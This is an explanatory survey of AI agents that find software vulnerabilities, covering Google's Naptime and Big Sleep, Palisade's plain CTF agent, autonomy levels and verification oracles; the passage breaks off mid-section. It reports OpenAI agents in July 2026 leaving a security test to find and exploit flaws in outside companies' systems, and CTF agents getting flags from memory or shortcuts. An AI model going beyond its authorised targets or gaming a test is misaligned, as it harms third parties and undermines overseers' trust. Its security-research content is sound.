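# Autonomous vulnerability discovery by language models: direct tool access and agent scaffolding

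## What it means for a language model to find a vulnerability on its own

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its security rules forbid, such as hand over another user's files or run an intruder's commands. For decades, specialists have looked for these flaws by reading code and running automatic tools over it. In 2024, specialists began in earnest to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. That year, Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Google's Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in the database engine SQLite. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published evidence in *SoK* and concluded that such systems can find flaws in real software, and prove them real, without human help.

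Some systems for finding vulnerabilities are little more than a model with a command line, while others are complex programs in which the model is one of many parts. How much the model contributes to the result matters because a company can withhold a model, but anyone can rebuild the surrounding software from a good description.

### From suspicion to patch

Finding a vulnerability starts with a suspicion, for example that a line of code copies data without checking its length, or that a permission check tests the wrong user. Most suspicions are wrong, so the finder builds a proof of concept, an input or small program that shows the flaw is real, often only by crashing the target. An exploit goes further and uses the flaw to do something an attacker wants. The finder then reports the flaw to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software. They triage the reports (sort real from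 false and urgent from trivial), write a patch and release it. Users then have to install the patch.

Anthropic, Claude's developer, went through these steps with the Firefox browser in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reported a memory flaw twenty minutes into the search, in the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages. One researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate virtual machine, two colleagues repeated the check, and the team sent a report to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, with a patch written by Claude. By the time they had finished, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla fixed most of the reported issues in its next release, Firefox 148.

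In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately and gives the maintainer time, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. Lbath and colleagues explain that this practice assumes discovery is scarce, so nobody else is likely to find the same flaw before the fix is ready. They cite an older estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers) each year. Once a patch is out, the flaw becomes an N-day, which is publicly known but still present on every machine that has not installed the update. In large companies, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, and attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw.

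### Why finding is not exploiting

Anthropic also gave Opus 4.6 the flaws the company had submitted to Mozilla and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. The model, which had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, produced only two exploits in several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000. Both worked only in a test environment where the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that confines a compromised web page.

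Finding a flaw and exploiting it require different information. A reader who knows what to look for can often see a flaw in the source code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that an exploit for a memory flaw usually has to control how the program's data are arranged in memory while it runs, and bypass protections that do not appear in the vulnerable code. But a few lines of code may be enough to exploit a simple flaw in a web application.

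Bajaj, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, ran into this difficulty in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Their agent worked out the cause of a crash in several hours without manual effort. It then spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's defences, until a human expert noticed a way around it through an unrelated part of the kernel. The agent did most of the remaining work, though the expert also had to steer it towards suitable techniques.

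That was also Opus 4.6, and the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it can change from one model to the next. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reran the Firefox test on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next model, and counted 181 working exploits, compared with two from Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview also found a memory flaw in a program that runs virtual machines and could not turn it into a working exploit. So a report that a model "found a vulnerability" does not establish what an attacker could do with it.

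### Memory bugs, logic bugs and the missing oracle

Languages such as C and C++ let a program access memory directly, and a program with a mistake in it can read the tenth element of a list that has only five. Such errors are called memory-safety bugs. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, recommends languages that prevent most of them, but operating systems and browsers still contain a lot of C and C++ code.

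These bugs can be verified automatically. A tool such as AddressSanitizer monitors a running program and stops it at the first forbidden memory access. It thus serves as an oracle, an automatic check of whether a claimed finding is real, so nobody has to rely on the model's word. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs Anthropic sent to Mozilla were genuine, though Anthropic concedes that some of those crashes had no bearing on security.

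A logic bug is a gap between what the code does and what its security policy requires, and it need not involve any forbidden operation. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Graylog, an application for managing log files. An ordinary user was allowed to create access tokens (digital keys) for their own account. Because the program checked permissions against the wrong person, that user could also obtain a token with an administrator's powers. The server returned the same successful response in both cases. The attack differs from normal use only in the relation between the person requesting the token and the token's owner, so a crash detector does not catch it.

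An oracle for such a bug has to be made largely by hand. For each of the 132 flaws in their benchmark, Yang and colleagues started with a written specification of the rule an attack would break, and human reviewers verified it. The team then built a hidden check for that rule and tested it on the vulnerable and patched versions of the software. XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, a guide from a company that sells automated security testing, describes a simpler method. The customer hides a secret value where the test account should not be able to reach it, and an agent that returns the value has shown that it got past the restriction. Both methods require someone to know in advance which boundary matters. Such oracles were also rare before agents. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, counted only two security-specific oracles among twelve automated testing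 systems.

Models can find logic bugs. Carlini and colleagues list several login bypasses that Mythos Preview discovered, but acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect check on whether such findings are correct. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the best agent succeeded in 23.11% of attempts, each limited to 20 minutes and $5. These limits don't seem to explain the low score, since larger budgets on a set of difficult tasks yielded only 8 successes in 160 attempts.

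Logic bugs and memory-corruption bugs are not always distinct. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) cites the developers of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, who say that most V8 vulnerabilities begin as logic bugs and become memory corruption only when someone exploits them.

### The older automatic methods

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches and favour inputs that reach new ones. The method scales well, but it needs a visible signal to guide it. The Linux flaw that Bajaj and colleagues studied survived more than four years of continuous fuzzing because it appeared only when two operations overlapped within a narrow window of time, and until then the fuzzer had no sign that it was getting closer. Static analysis examines code without running it, by matching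 known bad patterns or by tracing how outside data travels through the program. It raises false alarms because it considers behaviours the program can never show, and a pattern strict enough to avoid them will miss the same mistake written differently. Both methods need experts to set them up and read the results. In early uses in this field, language models assisted these older tools by writing inputs for a fuzzer or filtering out a static analyser's false alarms.

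### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program that runs some of that text as commands and adds the results to the model's next input. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just models using tools in a loop, with feedback from their environment.

An agent searching for vulnerabilities typically works in a loop. It reads part of the source code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that a function trusts a length supplied by an untrusted user. It writes an input that should cause trouble if the hypothesis is right and runs the program on it. It then checks whether the program crashes, gives an error message or behaves normally. Normal behaviour may mean that an earlier check blocked the input, in which case the agent reads that check and either changes the input or drops the idea. Carlini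 and colleagues describe a similar process, in which the agent also adds logging or starts a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its state) when it sees fit. A run ends with either a bug report and a proof of concept or a statement that there is no bug.

Finding a vulnerability differs from giving an opinion about code because the agent runs the program. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), which compares agents at filtering out false alarms, notes that a model without tools can neither verify its own output nor navigate a project with many files. Anthropic says that Claude works best with a "task verifier", a trusted check that the agent can consult repeatedly as it works. Such a check protects maintainers from false reports and helps the agent correct its mistakes, but agents looking for logic bugs mostly have neither benefit.

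### From a bare shell to a pipeline

In the simplest design, which has no loop, a person gives the model source code and asks it to find bugs. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), a review of Intel's technology for isolating virtual machines, used Google's Gemini in this way. The reviewers asked for bugs in each interface several times, then had Gemini check every report several times in separate requests, because it seldom changed its answer within one conversation. Gemini still sometimes missed the line that made an access safe, and triage and verification remained the bottleneck.

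The next design is a single agent with a shell, a text interface for running any program on a computer. The agent works inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems, where it chooses its own steps and writes whatever helper programs it needs. Other designers supply specialized tools. According to SC Media, Google's Naptime, the predecessor of Big Sleep, gave its model a code browser, a debugger, a reporting tool and a place to run Python scripts. How much specialized tools matter is an open question, but Bajaj and colleagues found one small piece of evidence by accident. They told an agent to examine a driver through a decompiler, which turns machine code back into a readable form, but forgot to start the decompiler. The agent used a standard command-line utility instead and still found bugs.

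Researchers can also run many copies of the same agent at once. In Carlini and colleagues' set-up, the model first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then examine one file each, starting with the highest-rated files, and a final agent reviews the reports and discards the trivial ones.

In a multi-stage pipeline, the designers set the order of work in advance. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, use one called DeepSec, in which a conventional program picks out suspicious files by pattern matching, an agent investigates them, and a fresh session labels each finding true, false, already fixed or uncertain. The case for this structure comes from companies that build such pipelines. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, defends its own design by arguing that a lone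 coding agent pursues one hypothesis at a time and fills its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, with only a small part of a real codebase. Park and Yun provide some contrary evidence. Their pipeline of four specialised agents found nine bugs from a hundred starting points, the best result in their comparison, but a single agent that divided up the work itself performed about as well.

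A scaffold, or harness, is everything around the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) includes the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tools, the way their output returns to the model, and the trimming of a conversation that has grown too long. By that definition every agent has a scaffold, so "direct access" and "scaffolding" are two ends of a scale. Systems along it differ in who decides the next step. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code written beforehand sets the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Carlini and colleagues' system is near the direct end, since each agent gets one paragraph of instructions and a container to work in. But even there the designers chose the file ranking, the division of labour and the final check, and the agents run inside Claude Code, a commercial product with substantial scaffolding of its own.

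### What "autonomous" leaves to people

Autonomy concerns how much a human still does, whereas the scale from shell to pipeline concerns how the designers divide the work between the model and their own code. A rigid pipeline may run for weeks without human help, while an agent that chooses its own steps may need help every hour. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from how capable the agent is. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) warns against confusing autonomy with automation, because a traditional scanner also runs unattended but only executes patterns that somebody set beforehand.

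Lbath and colleagues offer the most usable scale, modelled on the levels of driving automation. They grade finding, confirming and patching separately, and count a level only if most of the results are valid.

| Level | What the system does | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| A1 | Gives advice | Every action |
| A2 | Carries out steps that a human specifies | Planning the work |
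| A3 | Plans and runs the task | Preparing each target, or helping when the agent gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Choosing the target |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many over long periods | Nothing within the task |

By convention, a human checking the results afterwards does not lower the level of autonomy. A Google spokesperson could therefore tell reporters both that an expert reviews Big Sleep's findings before they go out and that the agent found and reproduced each flaw "without human intervention" (Dataconomy, 2025). Carlini and colleagues likewise use "fully autonomously" to mean that no human took part after the initial request. Anthropic's staff had still picked the software and written the prompt, and the company hired professional contractors to validate reports before maintainers saw them.

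Prompting is the hardest of these contributions to assess. Carlini and colleagues essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability in a given program. When Bajaj and colleagues searched the core of Apple's operating systems, they wrote a prompt for every combination of module and bug type, which narrowed the search before the agent read any code.

On this scale, most systems in 2024 were at A2, and the first A3 agents appeared that year. XBOW's agent was the first to reach A4, in mid-2025. Companies that invite bug reports through the platform HackerOne judged 72% of the agent's 886 closed reports genuine. A5 first occurred by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a security test turned to outside companies' systems without human direction, and found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities there.

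## Google's Naptime and Big Sleep: a model given a researcher's tools

In early 2024, the published evidence suggested that language models were bad at exploiting software. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, included small programs with planted flaws. The researchers generated these programs, each about 100 lines long, largely at random so that a model could not have memorised the answers. In one group of tests, the model had to cause a buffer overflow, in which an input too long for its allotted space spills into neighbouring memory. It earned half a mark for overwriting a number stored there and a full mark for replacing it with a value in the right range. Most models scored zero. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to change attack or defence much, but they noted that models that were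 better at programming scored higher, and they expected the results to improve.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) argued that the test itself accounted for much of the failure. They worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, and the test did not resemble their work. It gave the model a whole source file and required it to reply immediately with a single string that would break the program. The model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Meta's test involved very little elicitation, the effort evaluators put into bringing out a model's abilities. Glazunov and Brand warned that evaluators using tests like this might overlook a breakthrough in those abilities.

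### What Naptime changed

Glazunov and Brand had been building their own system since mid-2023. They called it Naptime because it might one day let them nap while it did their jobs. They had designed its four tools to mimic the way a human researcher works:

- The code browser displayed the source of any function the model named and listed the places where the program used it. This was more than a 100-line program needed, but the designers had large codebases in mind.
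- The Python sandbox let the model calculate and build exact inputs. Meta's tests required steps such as converting a number into its 32-bit binary form, which a short script does more reliably than a language model.
- The debugger let the model try its inputs on the running program.
- The reporter ended the run. If the model declared success, a separate controller program checked whether the target had really crashed. The model could also use the reporter to give up.

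The team also encouraged the model to reason at length, allowed it up to 16 steps per run, and repeated each task in up to 20 independent runs. They had hoped the model would consider several hypotheses within one run, but found this very inefficient. The model explored more ideas across separate runs, and the controller checked each result automatically, so nobody had to sort the successes from the failures.

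Naptime is closer to a bare shell than to a pipeline. Its designers chose the tools, but the model decided which to use and in what order.

### Separating the tools from the repeated attempts

With Naptime, the top score on Meta's buffer overflow tests rose from 5% to 100%. On the advanced memory corruption tests, which only required the model to crash the program, it rose from 24% to 76%. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo achieved both new top scores. The earlier 24% presumably came from another model, since GPT-4 Turbo had scored 16% in Meta's paper.

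Glazunov and Brand also ran the original test again under several conditions, which makes it possible to divide up the gain. They added AddressSanitizer, the memory-error detector, to the memory corruption tests, and later removed an unintended easy way of crashing some of the programs. GPT-4 Turbo scored as follows:

| Condition | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, easy crash removed |
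|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, Meta's conditions | 2% | 16% | 12% |
| One answer, with AddressSanitizer | not tested | 32% | 26% |
| Best of 20 answers (memory tests with AddressSanitizer) | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| One Naptime run | 71% | 36% | 32% |
| Best of 20 Naptime runs | 100% | 76% | 55% |

On buffer overflow, repeated attempts without Naptime scored only 20%, while a single run with Naptime scored 71%. The 20% consisted entirely of half marks, which a model could get by chance with an input of about the right length. Glazunov and Brand expected scores from repeated attempts without Naptime to level off at around 50%.

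On the memory corruption tests, by contrast, the detector alone doubled the score from 16% to 32%, because it recorded memory errors more consistently than the original test had. One Naptime run then added only four points. Most of the remaining gain came when the team combined the tools with repeated attempts. Going from one attempt to 20 added 40 points with Naptime, compared with 10 without it. The corrected tests show the same pattern at lower scores, with a top score of 55% for GPT-4 Turbo, so the 76% overstates what the model could do.

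Calling a Naptime run "one attempt" also understates how many tries the model had. In 16 steps, it could try an input in the debugger, see it fail and try another before reporting anything. The team did not test a model that could reason freely but had no tools, or one that had only an ordinary shell. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 Turbo did far better when it could work iteratively, but not that it needed these particular tools. Researchers who built simpler agents soon questioned whether such tools were necessary.

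The results also depended heavily on the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 2% with 20 plain answers to 99% with 20 Naptime runs, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose only from 19% to 21%. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to chain several tool calls together correctly to benefit from such an environment, and that smaller models rarely managed this within one run. Part of the weakness came from the prompt, which didn't mention that the program contained a vulnerability. When they added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

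Giving the model more steps also helped. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 60% of the original memory corruption tests in 20 runs of 16 steps, and 76% when the team doubled the number of steps.

Glazunov and Brand did not think Naptime was ready to help with their daily work. Every test program contained a bug, and the model could always reach it through the program's input. In a large real program, much of the work is deciding where to look and understanding what an attacker can control.

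### The search in SQLite

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. To decide where to look, the team used variant analysis, which means searching for bugs similar to one that has already been fixed. A programmer who makes a mistake in one place may have repeated it elsewhere, and attackers regularly exploit the remaining bugs. The earlier bug also gives the model a concrete theory to start from. Project Zero considered this a better fit for the models of 2024 than an open-ended search.

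The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the developers' description and the altered lines, and asked it to look for related problems that might still be in the current code.

The successful run, in autumn 2024, used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to how SQLite plans certain queries. The agent read the change, picked out functions that might now mishandle query conditions, and spent several steps examining them. It then adapted a test that SQLite's developers had included with the change. The test failed because it relied on an extension missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent identified the cause from the error message, looked for a built-in feature to replace the extension, and a few steps later produced an input that reached the target code. The input crashed the program,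 but through a slightly different bug from the one the agent had been investigating.

The agent was vague about what it was trying to trigger until its test input caused a crash. It then traced the cause of the crash, related the input to that cause and wrote a summary that the team judged almost ready to send to the developers.

SQLite refers to the columns of a table by number and uses -1 as a special value for something that is not an ordinary column. The flaw was in a function that treated -1 like any other column number when calculating a position in an array, so it could write to memory before the start of the array. The agent's copy of SQLite included a developers' check that halts the program in this situation. Release builds leave the check out, and when the team tested one, the stray write damaged a stored memory address that the program was about to use. The team therefore judged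 the flaw probably exploitable, though the agent had produced only a proof of concept and not an exploit.

The tools mattered here in a way they had not in Meta's small programs. Without the debugger, the agent would not have learned that its first test had failed, or why. The model also used knowledge that no tool supplied. The team remarked that the agent seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than they did, and in some runs it chose a suitable built-in feature without searching for one. People still chose the target, sorted the code changes and wrote the prompt. The team picked SQLite because competitors in a US government competition had recently used their own AI system to find a less serious bug there. The team did not publish how many runs found nothing, so the success rate is unknown.

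SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report in early October, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero believed the discovery was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. Google acknowledged that other AI tools had already discovered different types of vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*.

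### Why the fuzzers had missed it

SQLite was one of the more heavily fuzzed open-source projects, so the team investigated why nobody had found such a simple bug. Much of the reason was how the fuzzers were configured. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, was testing a version of SQLite that did not include the affected extension. Another fuzzing set-up contained an older copy of the function, without the bug. A third could have reached the bug, but few people seemed to use it.

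The team then tried to find the bug again with AFL, a popular fuzzer, after checking that its starting examples contained the necessary keywords. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. The team also tried making the task easier, but AFL seemed to find the bug quickly only when it started from an example very close to the crashing input. AFL guides its search by whether inputs reach new code, but reaching new code did not bring it closer to this crash.

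This is weaker evidence against fuzzing than it may sound, because 150 CPU-hours, about six days on a single processor core, is little computing time for a fuzzer. AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, since most of its random changes produce text that SQLite rejects as invalid before running it. The team admitted this, but did not report how much computing the agent had used, so the two cannot be compared on equal terms. The test also covered only one bug, which they chose because the agent had found it. They thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities. They saw more promise in the agent's ability to explain a crash, which could make bugs easier to sort and fix.

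### Big Sleep in 2025 and 2026

These results came from a much earlier generation of models. Google's president of global affairs later credited Big Sleep with finding another critical flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965, in *A summer of security* (Walker, July 2025). Walker wrote that only attackers had known about the flaw and that Google had stopped them before they could use it. He believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt.

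The agent again had a lead to start from. Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers, supplied information that led to the search. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that Google refused to give any details of how Big Sleep had stopped the attack, so outsiders cannot judge how closely that information pointed to the flaw. A precise tip would have left the agent with much less to do than a general warning about SQLite.

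The following month, Google announced 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* lists the video library FFmpeg and the image-processing program ImageMagick among the targets. Google initially withheld the details, so the announcement did not show how serious the flaws were. Cyberwarzone also mentions five flaws that Big Sleep reportedly found in WebKit, Apple's browser engine.

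The best-documented later use is in Chrome. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep found bugs in the browser's JavaScript engine and graphics code during 2025. In early 2026, the Chrome security team built a separate system around Gemini to search more of the browser with fewer false alarms. One bug it found had been in the code for more than 13 years. An attacker who had already taken over the process that displays a web page could have used the bug to trick the browser into reading files on the user's computer.

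The newer system has considerably more scaffolding than Naptime. The Chrome team added a store of information about past vulnerabilities and the full history of the code. They also asked developers to write down which parts of the program should trust which others, and added a second agent that uses those notes to criticise findings. The system can use models from different AI developers and scans the same code repeatedly, partly because a model may notice on one pass what it missed on another. An important difference from Naptime is that the AI analyses source code without running it, or "strictly at rest" in Google's words. Chrome's triage system tests any proof of concept afterwards.

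Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. These should not all be credited to Big Sleep, for which Google gives no separate count. SecurityWeek describes the 2026 system as essential to the increase, but outside researchers were also sending in far more reports, and by March Chrome had received more of them than in all of 2025. SecurityWeek had earlier reported that it was unclear which models had found the Chrome flaws, since Google also had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

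Big Sleep now checks new changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours, alongside CodeMender, another Google agent that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. In May 2026, the two agents kept more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, at least one of them critical. Big Sleep still starts from recent code changes, as it did in SQLite, but Google now uses it to catch new bugs before release. Google also still runs its fuzzers, which it finds especially effective for bugs that depend on interactions between distant parts of the browser.

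## Plain agents and bare models: hacking puzzles in 2024 and a Linux bug in 2025

In December 2024, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous uses of AI, reported results from a much plainer agent than Naptime. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's models solved 81 of 85 hacking puzzles using an ordinary command line. In May 2025, the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan described finding a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel with a model that had no tools and only read the code he gave it (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*).

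### The puzzles in InterCode-CTF

In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a vulnerable program or a set of files, and players submit it to prove they have solved the puzzle. *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a collection of 100 of these puzzles from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. For each puzzle, the agent receives a description, the files and a shell in a sandbox. In one, it has to find a file with a known name inside a copy of a disk. A program checks the submitted flag, so researchers can score any number of runs without reading them.

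The puzzles are short, and Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues took 3.5 minutes on average to solve one themselves. Most have little to do with finding vulnerabilities. The collection has 33 puzzles on general skills, 27 on reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), 19 on cryptography and 15 on forensics, but only six on exploiting programs or websites.

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 puzzles. It had ten turns for each, but every success came within the first four. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same command with small changes. Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, which suggested that models had little ability to exploit software. In September 2024, an agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100. Its developers credited the result to tools they built to let it use interactive programs, such as debuggers, which stay open and wait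 for the next command.

### What the plain agent contained

Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade started from the original InterCode agent, which showed the model only its last five commands and their results, and cut each result off at 500 characters. They gave the model its full history and raised the cut-off to 3,500 characters. They moved the agent to Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers, and installed the extra packages that models had tried to use in earlier runs. They also turned on OpenAI's "structured output" feature, which makes the model reply in a fixed format so that the surrounding program can reliably pick out the command. Unlike EnIGMA's developers, they banned text editors and other interactive programs.

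The team then had the model work through puzzles using ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", a known method in which the model writes down a thought about what it has seen before it chooses each command. In the final version, GPT-4o wrote the thoughts and commands for up to 30 turns, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, wrote a plan before the twelfth turn. The agent could try each puzzle up to five times, starting from scratch each time.

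Turtayev and colleagues also tried a more elaborate design called Tree of Thoughts. At every step, the agent proposed five commands, ran each one in a fresh copy of the environment and continued from the two most promising results. The design solved no more puzzles than the simpler agent, and the team found that giving ReAct extra attempts worked better.

The scaffold made a difference even though the agent was plain. With the original agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 puzzles in one attempt and 43 in ten. With Palisade's agent, it solved 79 in five attempts when it also wrote the plan itself. The model and the puzzles were the same, so the redesign accounts for at least 36 more puzzles with half as many attempts. Little of the redesign had anything to do with hacking, and much of it removed obstacles that the original agent had created for the model.

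### Taking the agent apart

To find out which parts mattered, Turtayev and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system at a time. The full agent solved 81 puzzles, and each change reduced that number:

| Change to the full agent | Solved (of 85) | Puzzles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker GPT-4o-mini writes thoughts and commands | 71 | 10 |
| Original command format instead of structured output | 73 | 8 |
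| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No plan | 78 | 3 |
| No extra packages | 78 | 3 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

Switching to the weaker model reduced performance the most, but removing structured output reduced it almost as much. Structured output ensures that the agent's commands and flags arrive in a usable form, but adds no security knowledge. An evaluator who overlooked such a formatting problem could easily mistake it for a lack of hacking skill.

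The smaller losses are hard to interpret. Turtayev and colleagues had noticed early on that an agent could solve a puzzle in one attempt and fail it in the next under identical settings, yet they report only one score for each change. A difference of two or three puzzles may therefore be chance. One part of the agent may also make up for the removal of another. For example, an agent without a plan still had five attempts and could find the flag by luck.

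In the ablation, the team also did not test the full agent with a single attempt or without the written thoughts, although they considered ReAct their most significant improvement.

GPT-4o-mini solved 71 puzzles in Palisade's agent, while the stronger GPT-4o solved only 43 in the original agent, even with twice as many attempts. GPT-4o-mini had a plan from o1-preview, but the plan added only about three puzzles to the full agent's total. The table therefore doesn't show that the model mattered more than the scaffold.

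ReAct does not help on every kind of task, either. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the framework behind these puzzles, tested it with GPT-3.5 Turbo on two other kinds. Compared with a simpler agent, ReAct raised success on database questions from 47.3% to 58.7% but lowered it on command-line tasks from 46.5% to 20.5%. The comparison was uneven, because the simpler agent kept trying until the environment confirmed a correct answer, while the ReAct agent had to decide for itself when it had finished.

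Letting the model see results and try again had a larger effect. In the same experiments, GPT-4 answered 9.1% of the database questions in a single reply and 73.7% when it had up to ten turns.

### Comparing 81 of 85 with 72 of 100

Palisade's 95% and EnIGMA's 72% come from different sets of puzzles. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15 of the 100 puzzles because twelve depended on internet resources that were no longer available, two required the model to look at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website. Palisade's agent solved 81 of the remaining 85, while EnIGMA solved 72 of the full 100. Palisade's agent would therefore still lead if all 15 excluded puzzles counted as failures, and its lead on the 85 is at least nine puzzles.

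Extra attempts could explain a gap of that size. Palisade's agent had five attempts, and in the original agent, going from one attempt to ten had let GPT-4o solve 17 more puzzles and GPT-4 solve 13 more. The comparison therefore does not establish that the plain agent was better than EnIGMA with the same number of attempts. It does show that an agent could solve nearly all of these puzzles without interactive tools, which was Turtayev and colleagues' main point.

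The comparison with DeepMind's 24 of 81 is weaker evidence about the effect of scaffolds, because DeepMind had tested an earlier model. However, a newer model does not always do better in an old scaffold. In the original agent, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 puzzles at the first attempt, while the more recent GPT-4o solved only 26. The original command format may have hindered GPT-4o more, since structured output later helped it write valid commands.

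The models might also have seen the answers in training, which would inflate the scores. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo got stuck and submitted flags that belonged to other puzzles. In another run, an agent visited a web address from a different puzzle and came back with that puzzle's flag. The team then told the agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which the team saw as a sign that the puzzles were straightforward.

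Without those nine puzzles, the agent's score would still be at least 72 of 76. But a model can remember how to solve a puzzle from a published solution without remembering the flag, and this test would not detect that. The team concluded that the training data probably included part of the collection, but believed the improvement from better agent design was real.

Later evidence at least partly supports them. In March 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in the picoCTF contest, where the puzzles were new. Claude came 297th out of 10,460 teams, of which 6,533 had solved at least one puzzle. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined more than 1,400 runs by agents built on six recent models, including runs on InterCode-CTF. In one InterCode run, the agent failed to download the program it needed, called the puzzle "well-known" and produced the correct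 flag anyway. Only 17 of the 1,056 flags across four collections came from memory or from outside sources such as published solutions.

A much more common weakness, seen in 151 cases, was that the agent came across the flag without carrying out an attack. On InterCode-CTF, a typical model demonstrated an attack for only 64% of the flags it recovered. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on trivial puzzles a proper solution can look like a shortcut, so the true share may be higher.

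For vulnerability discovery, the content of the puzzles is a bigger limitation than contamination. After Palisade's exclusions, the set contained only one puzzle on exploiting a program and two on websites. The agent solved all three, but that is almost no evidence of whether it could find a flaw in a browser or an operating system.

### Repeated attempts as a substitute for design

Extra attempts require only money and a way to recognise success, not design work. If each attempt independently has probability p of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of solving the puzzle within ten attempts.

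Gains over a whole collection level off sooner, because the easy puzzles fall first and the agent may have almost no chance of solving the rest. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports experiments on InterCode-CTF and two other collections that raised the number of attempts from one to ten and the number of turns from 10 to 30. Both changes raised the scores significantly, with diminishing returns. The paper cites an approximate formula for the share of puzzles solved within k attempts, which can be written as exp(−a/k^b), where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the agent and the puzzles. Under this formula, the share rises steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

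Giving an agent more turns has a different effect from giving it more attempts. In long runs, the agents often got stuck repeating the same command, and some filled their context window. A new attempt clears the history and gives the model a chance to start with a different idea. Tree of Thoughts offers a similar variety of ideas within one run, but it needs extra scaffolding to manage the branches and judge which are promising.

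This approach depends on an automatic way to check whether an attempt succeeded. In a CTF, the flag confirms success, so 99 failed attempts waste only computing time. When a model reads real source code and reports what looks wrong, there is no flag to check, so somebody has to read every report.

### A Linux flaw found by reading

Heelan worked without such an oracle. He had been examining ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and had found several flaws in it by hand. When OpenAI released its o3 model, he tested it on one of these flaws, a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. He sent the code to o3 in a single request, with no agent, no scaffold and no way for the model to run anything.

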